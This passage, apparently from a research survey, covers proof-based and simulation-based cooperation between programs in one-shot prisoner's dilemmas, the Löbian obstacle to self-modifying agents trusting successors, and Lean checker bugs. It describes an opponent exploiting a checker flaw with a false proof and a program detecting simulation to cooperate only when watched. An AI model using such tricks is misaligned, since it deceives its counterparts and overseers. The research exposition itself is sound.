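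The project covers twelve programs, which makes 78 pairings counting each program against its own copy, and it determines the outcome of 69 of them. Some outcomes, such as FairBot's defection against DefectBot, hold at every budget, while others hold only when the budget is large enough. For example, FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot once the proof fits within the budget, but the argument that such a proof exists doesn't show how long it is. Duclaux and colleagues also use the results to study which programs a population would adopt and what changes when programs see only part of each other's code.

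### Exchanging the two actions

At every budget, bounded FairBot defects against CUPOD and CUPOD cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues proved this by swapping the symbols for the two actions throughout a proof.

Formal statements refer to programs by number, and exchanging the two action symbols does not change a number. A statement about FairBot would therefore remain about FairBot when it should become one about CUPOD. Duclaux and colleagues instead refer to each program through a short calculation that contains both action symbols. The calculation for FairBot gives FairBot's number, and exchanging the symbols turns it into the calculation for CUPOD.

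The proofs' lengths must also match exactly, since a proof one symbol too long would exceed the budget. The axiom about the action symbols lists the two ways of assigning them 0 and 1, and exchanging the symbols reverses the list. Duclaux and colleagues include both orderings as axioms, so the new proof needs no extra step to convert one into the other.

FairBot's search therefore succeeds exactly when CUPOD's does. Since no defector can exploit FairBot, both searches must fail, and each program takes its default action.

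The argument needs a proof system that treats the two actions alike, though it does not use Löb's theorem. Critch and colleagues did not specify a proof system when they asked the question. If the system codes cooperation as 1 and defection as 0, swapping the actions in a valid proof may not produce another valid proof, so the argument does not settle the match in that system.

### A program that defects against everyone

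The formalisation also exposed an error in a published example. Critch and colleagues had defined a program called DIMCID, for "defect if my cooperation implies defection", which is meant to avoid being exploited. It searches for a proof that if it cooperates, its opponent defects. It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise. They set its match with CooperateBot as an easy exercise and gave the incorrect answer that both cooperate. That answer looks obvious because CooperateBot never defects.

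Duclaux and colleagues proved that DIMCID defects against every program, including CooperateBot, once its budget is large enough. An "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so if DIMCID defects, "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" is true whatever the opponent does. A proof that DIMCID defects can therefore be extended by a few lines into a proof of the statement it must prove in order to defect. This is the assumption of Löb's theorem, so DIMCID does find a proof and defects.

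The result also answers a question that Critch and colleagues left open about what happens when DIMCID plays bounded FairBot. DIMCID defects, and FairBot defects too because it finds no proof that DIMCID cooperates.

A similar program, CIMCIC, does not have this problem. It cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates" and defects otherwise. When CIMCIC finds a proof, it cooperates, so if the proof system is sound, its opponent must cooperate too. CIMCIC is therefore unexploitable, and Critch and colleagues proved that with a large budget it cooperates with its own copy and with bounded FairBot.

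### What it takes to prove that a search failed

In the nine unsettled pairings, the outcome depends on whether a program can prove, within its budget, a statement that is true only because another proof search fails. Duclaux and colleagues use a program called AntiBot to show that such a proof can be longer than any the failed search covered.

AntiBot works like the contrarian program that bounded FairBot does not cooperate with. It searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against its own copy, cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. In a sound proof system the search fails, because finding a proof would make AntiBot cooperate, and the proved statement would be false. AntiBot therefore defects, but any proof that it does so must be longer than k symbols. So when a search with budget k fails, there is not always a proof of at most k symbols that the program takes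 its default action.

AntiBot is contrived, but the same difficulty arises in matches where the truth is obvious. CupodTrollBot cooperates unless it proves that its opponent is an exact copy of CUPOD. Against bounded FairBot it finds no such proof, because FairBot's source code differs from CUPOD's, so it cooperates. FairBot will cooperate in return only if it can prove that CupodTrollBot cooperates, which requires proving that CupodTrollBot's proof search fails.

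The system can easily prove that FairBot's text differs from CUPOD's, but that doesn't rule out a proof that they are the same, since an inconsistent system proves everything. If the system had a contradiction with a proof slightly shorter than k symbols, a few more lines would turn it into a proof that FairBot is CUPOD, and the search would succeed. Conversely, if the search found a proof that they are the same, combining it with the easy proof that they differ would give a contradiction in about k symbols. Proving that the search fails is therefore roughly equivalent to proving that the system is consistent up to about k symbols.

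The system cannot prove its own consistency, but for any particular number n, it can prove that no proof of a contradiction has n or fewer symbols, because there are only finitely many candidates to check. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) points out that even someone who finds the general claim of consistency meaningless might accept these limited claims. The length of their proofs matters for FairBot.

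Harvey Friedman raised this question in 1979. According to *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016), Friedman proved that the shortest proof has at least n^ε symbols for some positive ε, and asked whether polynomially many symbols are enough. Pudlák later showed that they are. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* confirms that his result covers a large class of natural theories. For a proof system with an additional rule for naming an object without repeating its description, the lower bound rises to roughly n/(lg n)².

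FairBot needs a proof of consistency up to about k that itself has at most about k symbols. This length lies between the known limits. Whether the proof fits is open, as far as Duclaux and colleagues know, and they call this the bounded consistency problem. They prove that if FairBot's search succeeds against CupodTrollBot, the system can prove its own consistency up to slightly less than k in slightly more than k symbols, so showing that FairBot cooperates here would solve the problem. If the proof fits, both programs cooperate and get 2 each. If it doesn't, FairBot defects and gets 3, and CupodTrollBot gets 0.

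All nine unsettled pairings include either bounded FairBot or CIMCIC, the two programs among the twelve that cooperate only after finding a proof. One of them is CIMCIC against CUPOD, for which Critch and colleagues could rule out only one of the four possible outcomes. The remaining three are still possible:

- If CIMCIC proves that its cooperation implies CUPOD's, both cooperate.
- If CIMCIC's search fails and CUPOD proves that CIMCIC defects, both defect.
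- If both searches fail, CUPOD cooperates and CIMCIC defects.

### PrudentBot on a budget

PrudentBot cooperates only with opponents that provably defect against DefectBot, so in almost every important match it has to prove that a search failed. The unlimited version runs this check in a stronger system, PA+1.

Critch and colleagues asked whether a bounded PrudentBot exists. Duclaux and colleagues wrote one that runs both of its checks in the same proof system with the same budget k, and worked out how its matches end for large k. Several outcomes depend on whether the proof that a search failed fits within k. PrudentBot's payoff is listed first.

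| Opponent | If the proof does not fit | If the proof fits |
|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | PrudentBot defects, CooperateBot cooperates (3, 0) | The same |
| **DefectBot** | Both defect (1, 1) | The same |
| **FairBot** | Both defect (1, 1) | Both cooperate (2, 2) |
| **PrudentBot** | Both defect (1, 1) | Both cooperate (2, 2) |
| **CIMCIC** | Both defect (1, 1) | Both cooperate (2, 2) |
| **CUPOD** | PrudentBot defects, CUPOD cooperates (3, 0) | Both defect (1, 1) |

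If the proof does not fit within its limits, PrudentBot defects against all fourteen programs that Duclaux and colleagues tested it on, including its own copy. It would then make the same moves as DefectBot in these matches but take far longer to compute them. It would lose the property that made it attractive, which was cooperating with FairBot and its own copies while exploiting CooperateBot.

Giving the second check a larger budget than the first can solve this, but the budget it needs depends on the opponent's budget as well as PrudentBot's. By Pudlák's upper bound, a budget that is some polynomial in k is enough to prove that a search of budget k failed. A FairBot with a much larger budget might therefore fail the second check, even though it follows the same rule for cooperating. A designer could let the second budget grow with the opponent's, as G-fair programs do, but the search would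 take even longer.

Barasz and colleagues may be right that their theorems hold with suitable parameters, but they treated the choice of parameters as a detail. For PrudentBot, that choice can determine whether there is any cooperation.

### What a search costs

Memory is a smaller problem than time. A program can check candidate proofs one at a time and discard each afterward, so it needs to store little more than the current candidate, the proof checker's working data and the two programs' code.

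Time is a much larger problem. The blind search that Critch and colleagues wrote out uses an alphabet of 100 printable characters. There are 10⁸⁰ strings of 40 characters, about as many as there are atoms in the observable universe, and 40 characters are too few for a formal proof of anything useful about a program. Designers also don't know what budget to aim for, because nobody has calculated the threshold above which two FairBots cooperate. One open problem that Critch and colleagues list is to extend the Haskell program for modal agents so that it also gives the proof length each search needs.

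However, a program can try promising proofs first, because the proof of the bounded Löb theorem does not depend on the search order. Critch and colleagues point out that if the first string on the list is the proof that two bounded FairBots cooperate, both programs will find it and cooperate within a tiny fraction of a second. That proof has to match the details of both programs, so a stranger's FairBot would need a somewhat different one. The researchers expect practical programs to use guided search, as proof assistants such as Coq already do, and they note a trade-off between speed and how much the two implementations can differ.

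Trying likely proofs first can help bounded FairBot cooperate sooner, but not defect sooner. Against DefectBot there is no proof to find, so bounded FairBot must check every string up to its limit before it defects. A practical program would have to give up earlier, for example after trying a short list of candidates. It would still be unexploitable, because it would cooperate only after finding a valid proof. But the theorem about bounded FairBots assumes a complete search up to the limit, so the designer would need a new argument that two such programs cooperate.

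Critch and colleagues conjecture that two bounded FairBots with guided search could run on an ordinary computer and halt with mutual cooperation, but they leave building them as an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues give some reason for optimism, because language models wrote most of their proofs about such programs, though this took two months and human direction. Duclaux and colleagues did not run the programs' own proof searches, which they describe as computationally impractical. Their 69 results are theorems about what the programs would do if run to completion, and they do not list building a working pair among the problems they address.

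## Can an agent verify one that reasons more powerfully than it does?

An author cannot work out what a character much smarter than herself would do. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge explained that he never wrote a story about the first human with amplified intelligence because he had tried something similar and an editor rejected it. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes the start of the rejection letter: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

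Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov, could play as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted moves. Its programmers could not predict every move, because they had made it a better player than themselves, but they still knew that it would try to win. Arbital compares Deep Blue with an imaginary player, RandomBlue, that draws each move at random from the probabilities an observer assigns to Deep Blue's moves. The observer predicts the individual moves of both players equally well, but she expects far better results from Deep Blue because she knows how it chooses its moves.

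A person could in principle predict every move Deep Blue makes by working through its computations on paper. A reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* raises this as an objection, but admits that it would take far too long. Similarly, a weak program in an open-source game has its opponent's full code but may be unable to run it.

Proving one property of a program can be much easier than predicting all its choices. Suppose a program takes moves from a strong chess engine, plays each move if it is legal and resigns if it is not. A beginner at chess can prove that this program never makes an illegal move, because the proof only has to cover the legality check. FairBot's task is similar, since it only needs its opponent's action on one input. Knowing that action would not give FairBot any of its opponent's skill, so Vinge's argument does not show that the task is impossible.

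### FairBots with different axioms

One program can be more powerful than another because it has a larger proof budget or more axioms. Axioms matter even for programs with unlimited time.

Suppose a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA plays one that searches in PA+1000. Let A be the statement that the PA FairBot cooperates, and B the statement that the PA+1000 FairBot does. The PA FairBot's code gives □B → A. The PA+1000 FairBot cooperates if PA+1000 proves A, and PA proves that every proof in PA is also a proof in PA+1000, so □A → B. The derivation for two ordinary FairBots started from these same two implications, so both programs cooperate. They can find the same proof, which uses none of PA+1000's extra axioms.

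The PA FairBot's proof does not show what else PA+1000 can prove, and it does not depend on the opponent's extra axioms being true. The FairBot that wrongly assumes PA is inconsistent is also a safe partner, and its false axiom puts only its own designer at risk.

Barasz and colleagues require that both programs' systems prove everything that some common core proves, and that the core itself can prove this. Without the second condition, cooperation can fail. For example, an agent might cooperate if PA+1 is consistent and PA proves that its opponent cooperates. Since PA+1 is consistent, the agent responds to every such proof by cooperating. But PA cannot prove that PA+1 is consistent, so FairBot cannot prove that the agent would respond, and both defect.

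### PrudentBots that defect against each other

PrudentBot cooperates if and only if it finds a proof in PA that its opponent cooperates with it and a proof in PA+1 that its opponent defects against DefectBot. Let StrongPrudentBot be the same agent with both checks one level higher, in PA+1 and PA+2. Each cooperates with a copy of itself, but the two defect against each other.

In the chain of worlds, "PA proves X" is true at a world if X holds at every lower world. For PA+1 we ignore world 0, and for PA+2 we ignore worlds 0 and 1.

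| Match | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PrudentBot against DefectBot** | C | D | D | D |
| **StrongPrudentBot against DefectBot** | C | C | D | D |
| **PrudentBot against StrongPrudentBot** | C | C | D | D |
| **StrongPrudentBot against PrudentBot** | C | C | C | D |

StrongPrudentBot cooperates with DefectBot at world 1 because the only lower world is world 0, which PA+1 ignores. PrudentBot checks that its opponent defects against DefectBot, and this check also ignores only world 0. From world 2 on, the check therefore includes StrongPrudentBot's cooperation with DefectBot at world 1, so StrongPrudentBot fails it and PrudentBot defects. StrongPrudentBot still cooperates at world 2 because PrudentBot cooperated at world 1, but from world 3 on it takes PrudentBot's defection at world 2 into account and defects too, which gives each designer a payoff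 of 1.

Suppose we raise PrudentBot's check on DefectBot from PA+1 to PA+2 and leave its other check in PA. The raised check also excludes world 1, and StrongPrudentBot defects against DefectBot at every world from 2 on, so StrongPrudentBot passes. PrudentBot already passed StrongPrudentBot's check. Each agent then only has to prove that the other cooperates, and the calculation gives cooperation at every world. The change does not make PrudentBot exploitable.

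By the same calculation, two PrudentBots cooperate exactly when each checks the other's play against DefectBot in a stronger system than the one the other uses to look for cooperation. Barasz and colleagues suggest using a much higher PA+n for this check, but no n is high enough for every opponent, since another designer can always have her program look for cooperation in PA+n itself.

Extra axioms can also lower an agent's payoff. An ordinary PrudentBot cooperates with a FairBot that uses PA but defects against one that uses PA+1, so the FairBot with the stronger system earns 1 instead of 2. PrudentBot checks in PA+1 whether its opponent defects against DefectBot. Proving this for the FairBot that uses PA+1 requires proving that PA+1 is consistent, which can't be done in PA+1. A weaker system can show that a statement is provable in a stronger one by producing the proof, but it generally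 can't show that a statement is unprovable there.

### The Löbian obstacle

Researchers first studied trust in stronger reasoners by asking when an AI system could safely replace itself with an improved version. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) introduced "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of very similar agents that then do the same. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares (2015) ask how an agent could reason reliably about future versions far more intelligent than itself. By Vinge's argument, the agent has to approve a new version's design without knowing what that version will do in each case.

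*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a simple agent that has a safe fallback action, such as doing nothing. A clever component that the agent does not fully trust suggests another action and supplies a proof, in a formal system T, that this action is at least as good as the fallback. The agent checks the proof and takes the suggested action if the proof is valid. Otherwise it takes the fallback. Anyone who believes T is sound can see that this agent does at least as well as its fallback.

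Now suppose the suggested action is to install a successor of the same design, which also uses T and has an equally good fallback. The agent would like to approve it by the following argument:

1. The successor will either take its fallback or take an action that T proves to be at least as good.
2. If T proves that an action is at least as good as the fallback, then it is.
3. Therefore the successor will do at least as well as its fallback.

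T can prove line 1 from the successor's code. Line 2 is true if T is sound, but the agent needs T to prove it for every action the successor might take. By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if this is provable, then it is true" only for statements it can already prove. T would therefore have to prove that every possible action is at least as good as the fallback. A sound T cannot prove this unless the fallback really is the worst choice available, so the agent cannot approve its successor by this argument. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, also blocks a successor with a system stronger than T, because trusting everything the stronger system proves would include trusting everything T proves.

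Complete trust in one's successors leads to mistakes, even when they reason exactly as the agent does, so the obstacle is more than a technical nuisance. Fallenstein and Soares imagine an agent that wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. It can press the button now or leave itself unchanged until the next step. It reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have an argument that the button will get pressed later. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it may as well wait. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the agent never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. An agent that uses an ordinary formal system cannot complete the argument for waiting, so it presses the button.

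There are partial solutions. An agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker proof system. For example, it could start with the seventh in a series of systems, each of which has an axiom that the one below it proves only truths. It could then rewrite itself seven times before running out. Fallenstein and Soares describe an infinite series in which each system can prove that the next is right about a limited class of statements, such as that the AI does not destroy the world before a given time. An agent using this series can rewrite itself any number of times.

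Others have replaced formal proofs with probabilistic reasoning. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with the observation that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents who reason with probabilities, and sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility would tile. But avoiding the obstacle is not enough, as Fallenstein and Soares report that an earlier probabilistic system was subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

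### Why the obstacle does not stop FairBot

FairBot can verify a stronger opponent using only the fact that the opponent's code cooperates if it finds a certain proof. FairBot does not have to prove that the opponent's reasoning is correct.

Löb's theorem helps two FairBots cooperate, although it was the problem for successors. If the FairBots find a proof that both will cooperate, they cooperate, which makes the statement true. A successor instead looks for a proof that some action will turn out well, and finding one does not make the action turn out well. The successor's code is therefore not enough to show that the action will turn out well if there is a proof that it will.

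FairBot therefore verifies only that its opponent will cooperate with it in this game. When it cooperates with a FairBot that uses PA+1000, it has not verified that the opponent's other theorems are true, or that the opponent would cooperate in a different game. For example, the FairBot with the false axiom reliably cooperates with an ordinary FairBot, even though the theorems it proves can't be trusted.

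This suggests a narrower way to approve a successor that the obstacle does not rule out. If an agent must never send a particular command, it can approve a successor of any strength whose last step blocks that command, because the guarantee does not depend on the successor's reasoning. The method works only for properties that code can enforce directly, such as "cooperates if it finds this proof", and not for properties like "always takes the better action".

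### Letting the stronger agent supply the proof

Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so a stronger agent could find the proof that a weaker agent needs and hand it over. Code that comes with a proof of its own properties is called proof-carrying code.

Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, applies this idea to systems that modify themselves. A proposer, which may be a person or a language model, submits a change with evidence for it, and a small trusted "gate" checks the evidence. Her example is an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) whose rules users can change. The gate requires a proof that each change only adds to what the interpreter could already do. It accepts a rule that treats applying a number as multiplication, so that (2 3 4) gives 24 while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. It rejects a rule that would double every numerical result. The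 gate's criteria can also change, but only if another gate one level up approves.

In an open-source game, bounded FairBot could check any proofs its opponent supplies before starting its own search. This changes only the order of the search, which does not affect the bounded version of Löb's theorem, and a bad proof wastes only a little time. Skipping the search and relying entirely on the supplied proof would be riskier, because the theorem assumes the search. FairBot's action would then depend on which proof it received, so the proof would have to be about a match whose outcome depends on that same proof.

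A supplied proof saves the weaker agent time, but it can't make up for missing axioms. StrongPrudentBot could not get PrudentBot to cooperate by sending it a proof in PA+1 that StrongPrudentBot defects against DefectBot, because no such proof exists. It could send a proof in PA+2, but PrudentBot would reject it. Before PrudentBot could accept such a proof, its designer would have to accept that PA+1 is consistent, which no proof in PA+1 can establish.

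The weaker agent also has to ask for a proof of the right statement. Levine describes a tool that returns a correct formal proof of something weaker than the mathematician intended. FairBot avoids this because it fixes the statement itself, "my opponent outputs C when given my code", and leaves only the proof to others. Choosing the statement is easy in a prisoner's dilemma, where only one output matters. For ordinary software, Metz explains in *Cyber Defence* that someone must first write a formal specification of how the program should behave, and designers cannot foresee everything that will go wrong.

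### Errors in the checker

The weaker agent must also trust its checker. People are already in this position. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI model, Claude. His proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, which nobody could read through. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the non-profit organisation behind Lean ran the code through its checker and announced "full confidence" the next day. A small program in Lean called the kernel decides whether a proof is valid.

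Three errors came to light in Lean that summer, two of them in the kernel:

- On 22 July, Lean's release notes (2026) announced a fix for an error that let a malicious program trick the kernel into accepting a proof of any statement at all. Patrick Hulin had found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack worked only if the malicious program ran in the same process as the kernel, and it did not affect the tool that Lean recommends for checking possibly dishonest proofs.
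- Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about whole numbers, which he had produced with AI assistance. Lean accepted it because of another error in the kernel, according to a report quoted by skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Lean's notes for 28 July (2026) state that this error could get past the recommended tool as well.
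- In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean marking a nonsensical short proof as correct. The flaw was outside the kernel, in a function that cuts up strings of text. The company found it while trying out GPT-5.6 for reviewing code.

These errors do not cast much doubt on proofs by people who want a correct result, since they are unlikely to trigger an error by accident. But an opponent in a prisoner's dilemma has a reason to look for them. Suppose a stronger agent finds a text that FairBot's checker wrongly accepts as a proof of 0 = 1. The agent can add a few lines to turn it into an accepted "proof" that the agent cooperates. FairBot then cooperates, the agent defects, and FairBot's designer gets 0. Finding such a text is easier because FairBot has to reveal its source code, including the checker.

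In theory, FairBot would be no safer if it refused all supplied proofs. If the false proof fits within its budget, an exhaustive search will find it, and FairBot will cooperate even with DefectBot. In practice, no search gets that far. A program that tests only its own candidates will probably never find the error, but if it accepts proofs from an opponent, the opponent can choose which proofs it checks.

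One defence is to use several checkers written by different people, since a false proof then has to pass all of them. Programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in several languages, and an error in one is unlikely to be present in another, but a single proof can exploit a different error in each. Nanoda, an independent checker, did not have the error behind the Collatz "disproof". Kumar demonstrated a proof that exploited that error in Lean and an unrelated one in nanoda.

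A designer could also prove that her checker is correct. The claim that a given program accepts only valid PA proofs is an ordinary statement about code, which PA may well be able to prove, unlike the claim that valid PA proofs lead only to true conclusions. She would still need another checker for that proof, and hardware that runs both as intended. Another option is to keep the checker very simple, for example by accepting only a plain list of formulas and running no code that comes with them. That would have blocked the attack Hulin found, although even a simple checker has to handle strings of text. It would also make proofs longer, which matters for a program with a limited budget.

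Lean's developers released a fix within an hour of the report about the Collatz "disproof". Fixing an error afterwards is good enough for mathematics, where people can withdraw a theorem they accepted by mistake. In a one-shot game, FairBot has already acted by the time anyone discovers the error, and the opponent has no reason to report it beforehand. If the opponent might be able to find such errors, a proof that passes the check could mean either that the opponent will cooperate or that it has exploited an error in the checker. FairBot's designer has to judge which is more likely, and no proof that FairBot could check would settle the question.

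## Can agents reach the same cooperation without proofs?

Two programs that simulate each other never finish. Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed a simple fix in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018). His program is called the ε-grounded FairBot, and its designer picks a small probability ε, such as 0.01. The program then does one of two things:

- With probability ε, it cooperates without looking at its opponent.
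- Otherwise, it runs the opponent's code with its own code as input and copies the resulting action.

It needs no formal system or proof checker and takes only a few lines to write.

### Why the simulations end

Suppose both designers submit this program. Each copy cooperates at once with probability ε and otherwise simulates the other, which follows the same rule. The chance that the chain reaches at least n simulations is (1−ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards 0 as n grows, so the programs halt with probability 1. The chain ends with a copy that cooperates without simulating. The copy that simulated it cooperates in response, and so on outward, so both programs always cooperate in the actual match.

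The expected number of nested simulations is the sum of (1−ε)ⁿ over n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, which is (1−ε)/ε. That is 9 if ε is 0.1 and 99 if ε is 0.01. However, if ε is 0.1 and a strict time limit allows at most 49 nested simulations, each program runs out of time in about one match in 200.

The choice has to be random because a deterministic program always does the same thing with the same input. Every copy in the chain gets the same input, so if the outermost copy started a simulation, all the others would too. Howard's time-limited simulators defected when they ran out of time, whereas the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates when it stops.

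Only one of the two programs needs the random step. If an ε-grounded FairBot meets a program that always simulates and copies, the chain of simulations still ends and both cooperate. Because the random step carries a small risk, a designer might prefer to leave it out and rely on the other designer to include it. If both designers leave it out, neither program halts.

Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The innermost simulation corresponds to the first round and the actual match to the last. He shows how to turn any strategy that looks only at the opponent's last move into a program for the one-shot game. The program inherits properties of the strategy, such as how far others can exploit it.

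### Why defecting does not pay

With the standard payoffs, a player gets 1 for defecting plus 2 if the other player cooperates. Suppose an opponent cooperates with probability p against the ε-grounded FairBot. The ε-grounded FairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1−ε)p, so the opponent's designer expects

(1−p) + 2(ε + (1−ε)p) = 1 + 2ε + (1−2ε)p.

DefectBot has p = 0 and earns 1+2ε, while a program that always cooperates earns 2. If ε is below one half, the payoff rises with p, so no program earns more than 2. Two ε-grounded FairBots are therefore a program equilibrium. The limit on ε depends on the payoffs. It is two thirds in Oesterheld's examples, where the payoffs are 3 for mutual cooperation and 4 for exploiting a cooperator.

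This calculation assumes that the opponent is equally likely to cooperate in a simulation and in the actual match. That is true in an open-source game as defined, because the opponent gets the same input both times. Real software might detect a simulation in some other way, for example from the computer's clock, and then cooperate in the simulation but defect in the match.

Unlike FairBot, the ε-grounded FairBot is slightly exploitable. It cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so its designer expects a payoff of 1−ε instead of 1. A smaller ε reduces this loss but makes the simulations longer.

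It also cooperates with CooperateBot, which Daniel Filan regrets in his interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026). Oesterheld replies that a strategic designer might have submitted CooperateBot as part of a plan. Suppose the designer picks a program at random from a list that begins with CooperateBot. Each later program cooperates only if its opponent would cooperate with the program before it. Defecting against CooperateBot gains one unit if the designer picked CooperateBot, but loses two if the designer picked the next program. Defecting therefore brings no expected gain if the next program is at least half as likely to be picked as CooperateBot.

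Exploiting CooperateBot is also hard for a program that relies on simulation. The program would need to determine whether its opponent would still cooperate if the program defected, but running the opponent on the program's own code shows only how the opponent responds to the program as it is.

### Do simulators and provers cooperate with each other?

FairBot and the ε-grounded FairBot work so differently that two designers who each wanted cooperation might seem likely to miss it. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, proves that the two programs cooperate. Let A be the statement that FairBot cooperates with the ε-grounded FairBot, and let B be the statement that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with FairBot. PA can prove each of these in turn:

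1. □B → A. FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that its opponent does.
2. A → B. The ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates outright or copies FairBot.
3. □B → B. This follows from lines 1 and 2.
4. B. This follows from line 3 by Löb's theorem.

FairBot finds the proof of B and cooperates, and the ε-grounded FairBot does too. The proof in PA has to cover a program that makes random choices, so Oesterheld gives the program an endless string of random bits as an extra input. If ε is 1/8, for example, the program cooperates outright when the string begins with three zeros. The proof then needs only two cases, strings that begin with three zeros and strings that don't.

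CIMCIC, the program that looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates", also cooperates with the ε-grounded FairBot. The proof it needs is line 2 with CIMCIC substituted for FairBot, so this match doesn't require Löb's theorem.

PrudentBot is a harder case because it cooperates only with opponents that provably defect against DefectBot. The ε-grounded FairBot occasionally cooperates with DefectBot, so it fails this check and PrudentBot defects. Oesterheld therefore relaxes the check, which now requires only that the opponent provably defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. Both programs cooperate when θ is at most 1−ε.

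The relaxed check does not need PA+1 in this match. The ε-grounded FairBot runs DefectBot and copies its move, and PA can verify this computation directly because it involves no failed proof search.

FairBot, CIMCIC, the relaxed PrudentBot and the ε-grounded FairBot all cooperate with one another, and any two of them form a program equilibrium if ε is small enough. CliqueBot defects against all four.

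These proofs use versions of FairBot and PrudentBot with unlimited proof searches, which no program could simulate. An ε-grounded FairBot could simulate bounded FairBot, but it would have to run bounded FairBot's entire proof search, so playing against a prover can take far more computation than playing against a copy of itself.

### What each method costs

The table compares three ways for a program to cooperate with its own copy in a one-shot game.

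| | CliqueBot | Bounded FairBot | ε-grounded FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Work against its own copy** | Comparing two texts | Finding a proof, which is impractical by blind search | (1−ε)/ε simulations on average |
| **If the opponent's designer rewords her code** | Defects | Cooperates if a proof still fits its budget | Cooperates if the behaviour is unchanged |
| **Expected payoff against DefectBot** | 1 | 1 | 1−ε |

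Filan considers the repeated simulation wasteful because the programs go back and forth without gaining any information, whereas the length of a Löbian proof does not depend on ε. Oesterheld agrees but suggests that a compiler could remove most of the waste. It could detect that two ε-grounded FairBots are playing and draw the number of simulations at random without running them. In the prisoner's dilemma, it could even determine immediately that both will cooperate.

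The better method also depends on the opponent. If the opponent is a large neural network, proving anything about its output may be impossible, but running it is easy. Proofs work better against an opponent whose code is simple but slow to run.

### Three players and shared random numbers

With three players, a natural approach is to simulate both opponents and cooperate only if both do. Each simulation then starts two more with probability 1−ε, so new simulations tend to start faster than old ones end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) proves that if ε is below one half, the programs halt with probability at most ε/(1−ε), which is one in nine for ε = 0.1.

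Simulating one randomly chosen opponent is sometimes enough for cooperation. In a three-player prisoner's dilemma, a program can copy that opponent's move. Defecting hurts everyone else equally, so the program does not have to work out who defected first.

Simulating the other players can fail when a punishment has to target a particular player. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3 each, or defect, which gives 8 to the defector and nothing to the others. Player 1 can take 3 from either of them and give it to the other. If Player 1's program simulates Player 2 and sees a defection, it can't tell whether Player 2 defected unprovoked or in response to a simulated defection by Player 3, so it doesn't know which of them to punish.

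Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program looks for the first number below ε. If that number is at the top of the list, the program acts without simulating anyone. Otherwise, it removes one or more numbers from the top and simulates all the players, itself included, with the shorter list. Each level of simulation moves the same number closer to the top, and every chain of simulations ends when the number gets there.

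For example, if the fourth number is the first one below ε, the programs simulate three earlier rounds and then play the match. Unlike the ε-grounded FairBot, which receives only its opponent's last move, each program receives the full history of those rounds, so it can use strategies that depend on it, such as never cooperating again after someone has defected.

Running every simulation separately would take infinitely long on average when ε is small, even though the programs halt with probability 1. Most of the simulations are duplicates, however. If the programs store and reuse each result, the expected running time is finite and grows only polynomially with 1/ε, provided that choosing an action from the history is fast enough.

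With shared random numbers, these programs can sustain any outcome in which each player's average payoff is higher than the level the others could hold her to by punishing her. Tennenholtz proved the same kind of folk theorem using programs that compare texts. The new programs don't need identical texts, but their designers still have to agree on a list of random numbers and on ε. Oesterheld concedes to Filan that the original ε-grounded FairBot does not require this agreement. If the designers choose slightly different values of ε, the programs still halt, but we can no longer use the theorem to predict what they will do.

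### What private random numbers cannot sustain

Without a shared list of random numbers, each program uses its own in its simulations. The programs still halt, but two of them may simulate entirely different histories and so fail to punish a defector together.

Cooper and colleagues give the example of three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects alone gets 14, and the others get nothing. One lawyer cannot stop a defector, but if two pirates each hire a lawyer, the lawyers enforce an equal split and everyone gets 9, whatever the third pirate does. With shared random numbers, the two honest pirates detect the same defections and hire lawyers together, so all three cooperate.

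With private random numbers, the first pirate can defect with probability 3/4 in such a way that each of the others detects defection with probability at most 3/4, independently of each other and of whether she really defects. If they respond by hiring lawyers, both do so with probability at most 9/16, and she expects 10.75 gold pieces. If they respond by defecting, she expects about 10.66. Either way, she expects more than she would get by cooperating.

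Cooper and colleagues prove that no programs can achieve full cooperation among the pirates if they use private random numbers and learn about their opponents only by running them. It is still an open question exactly which outcomes such programs can sustain in general.

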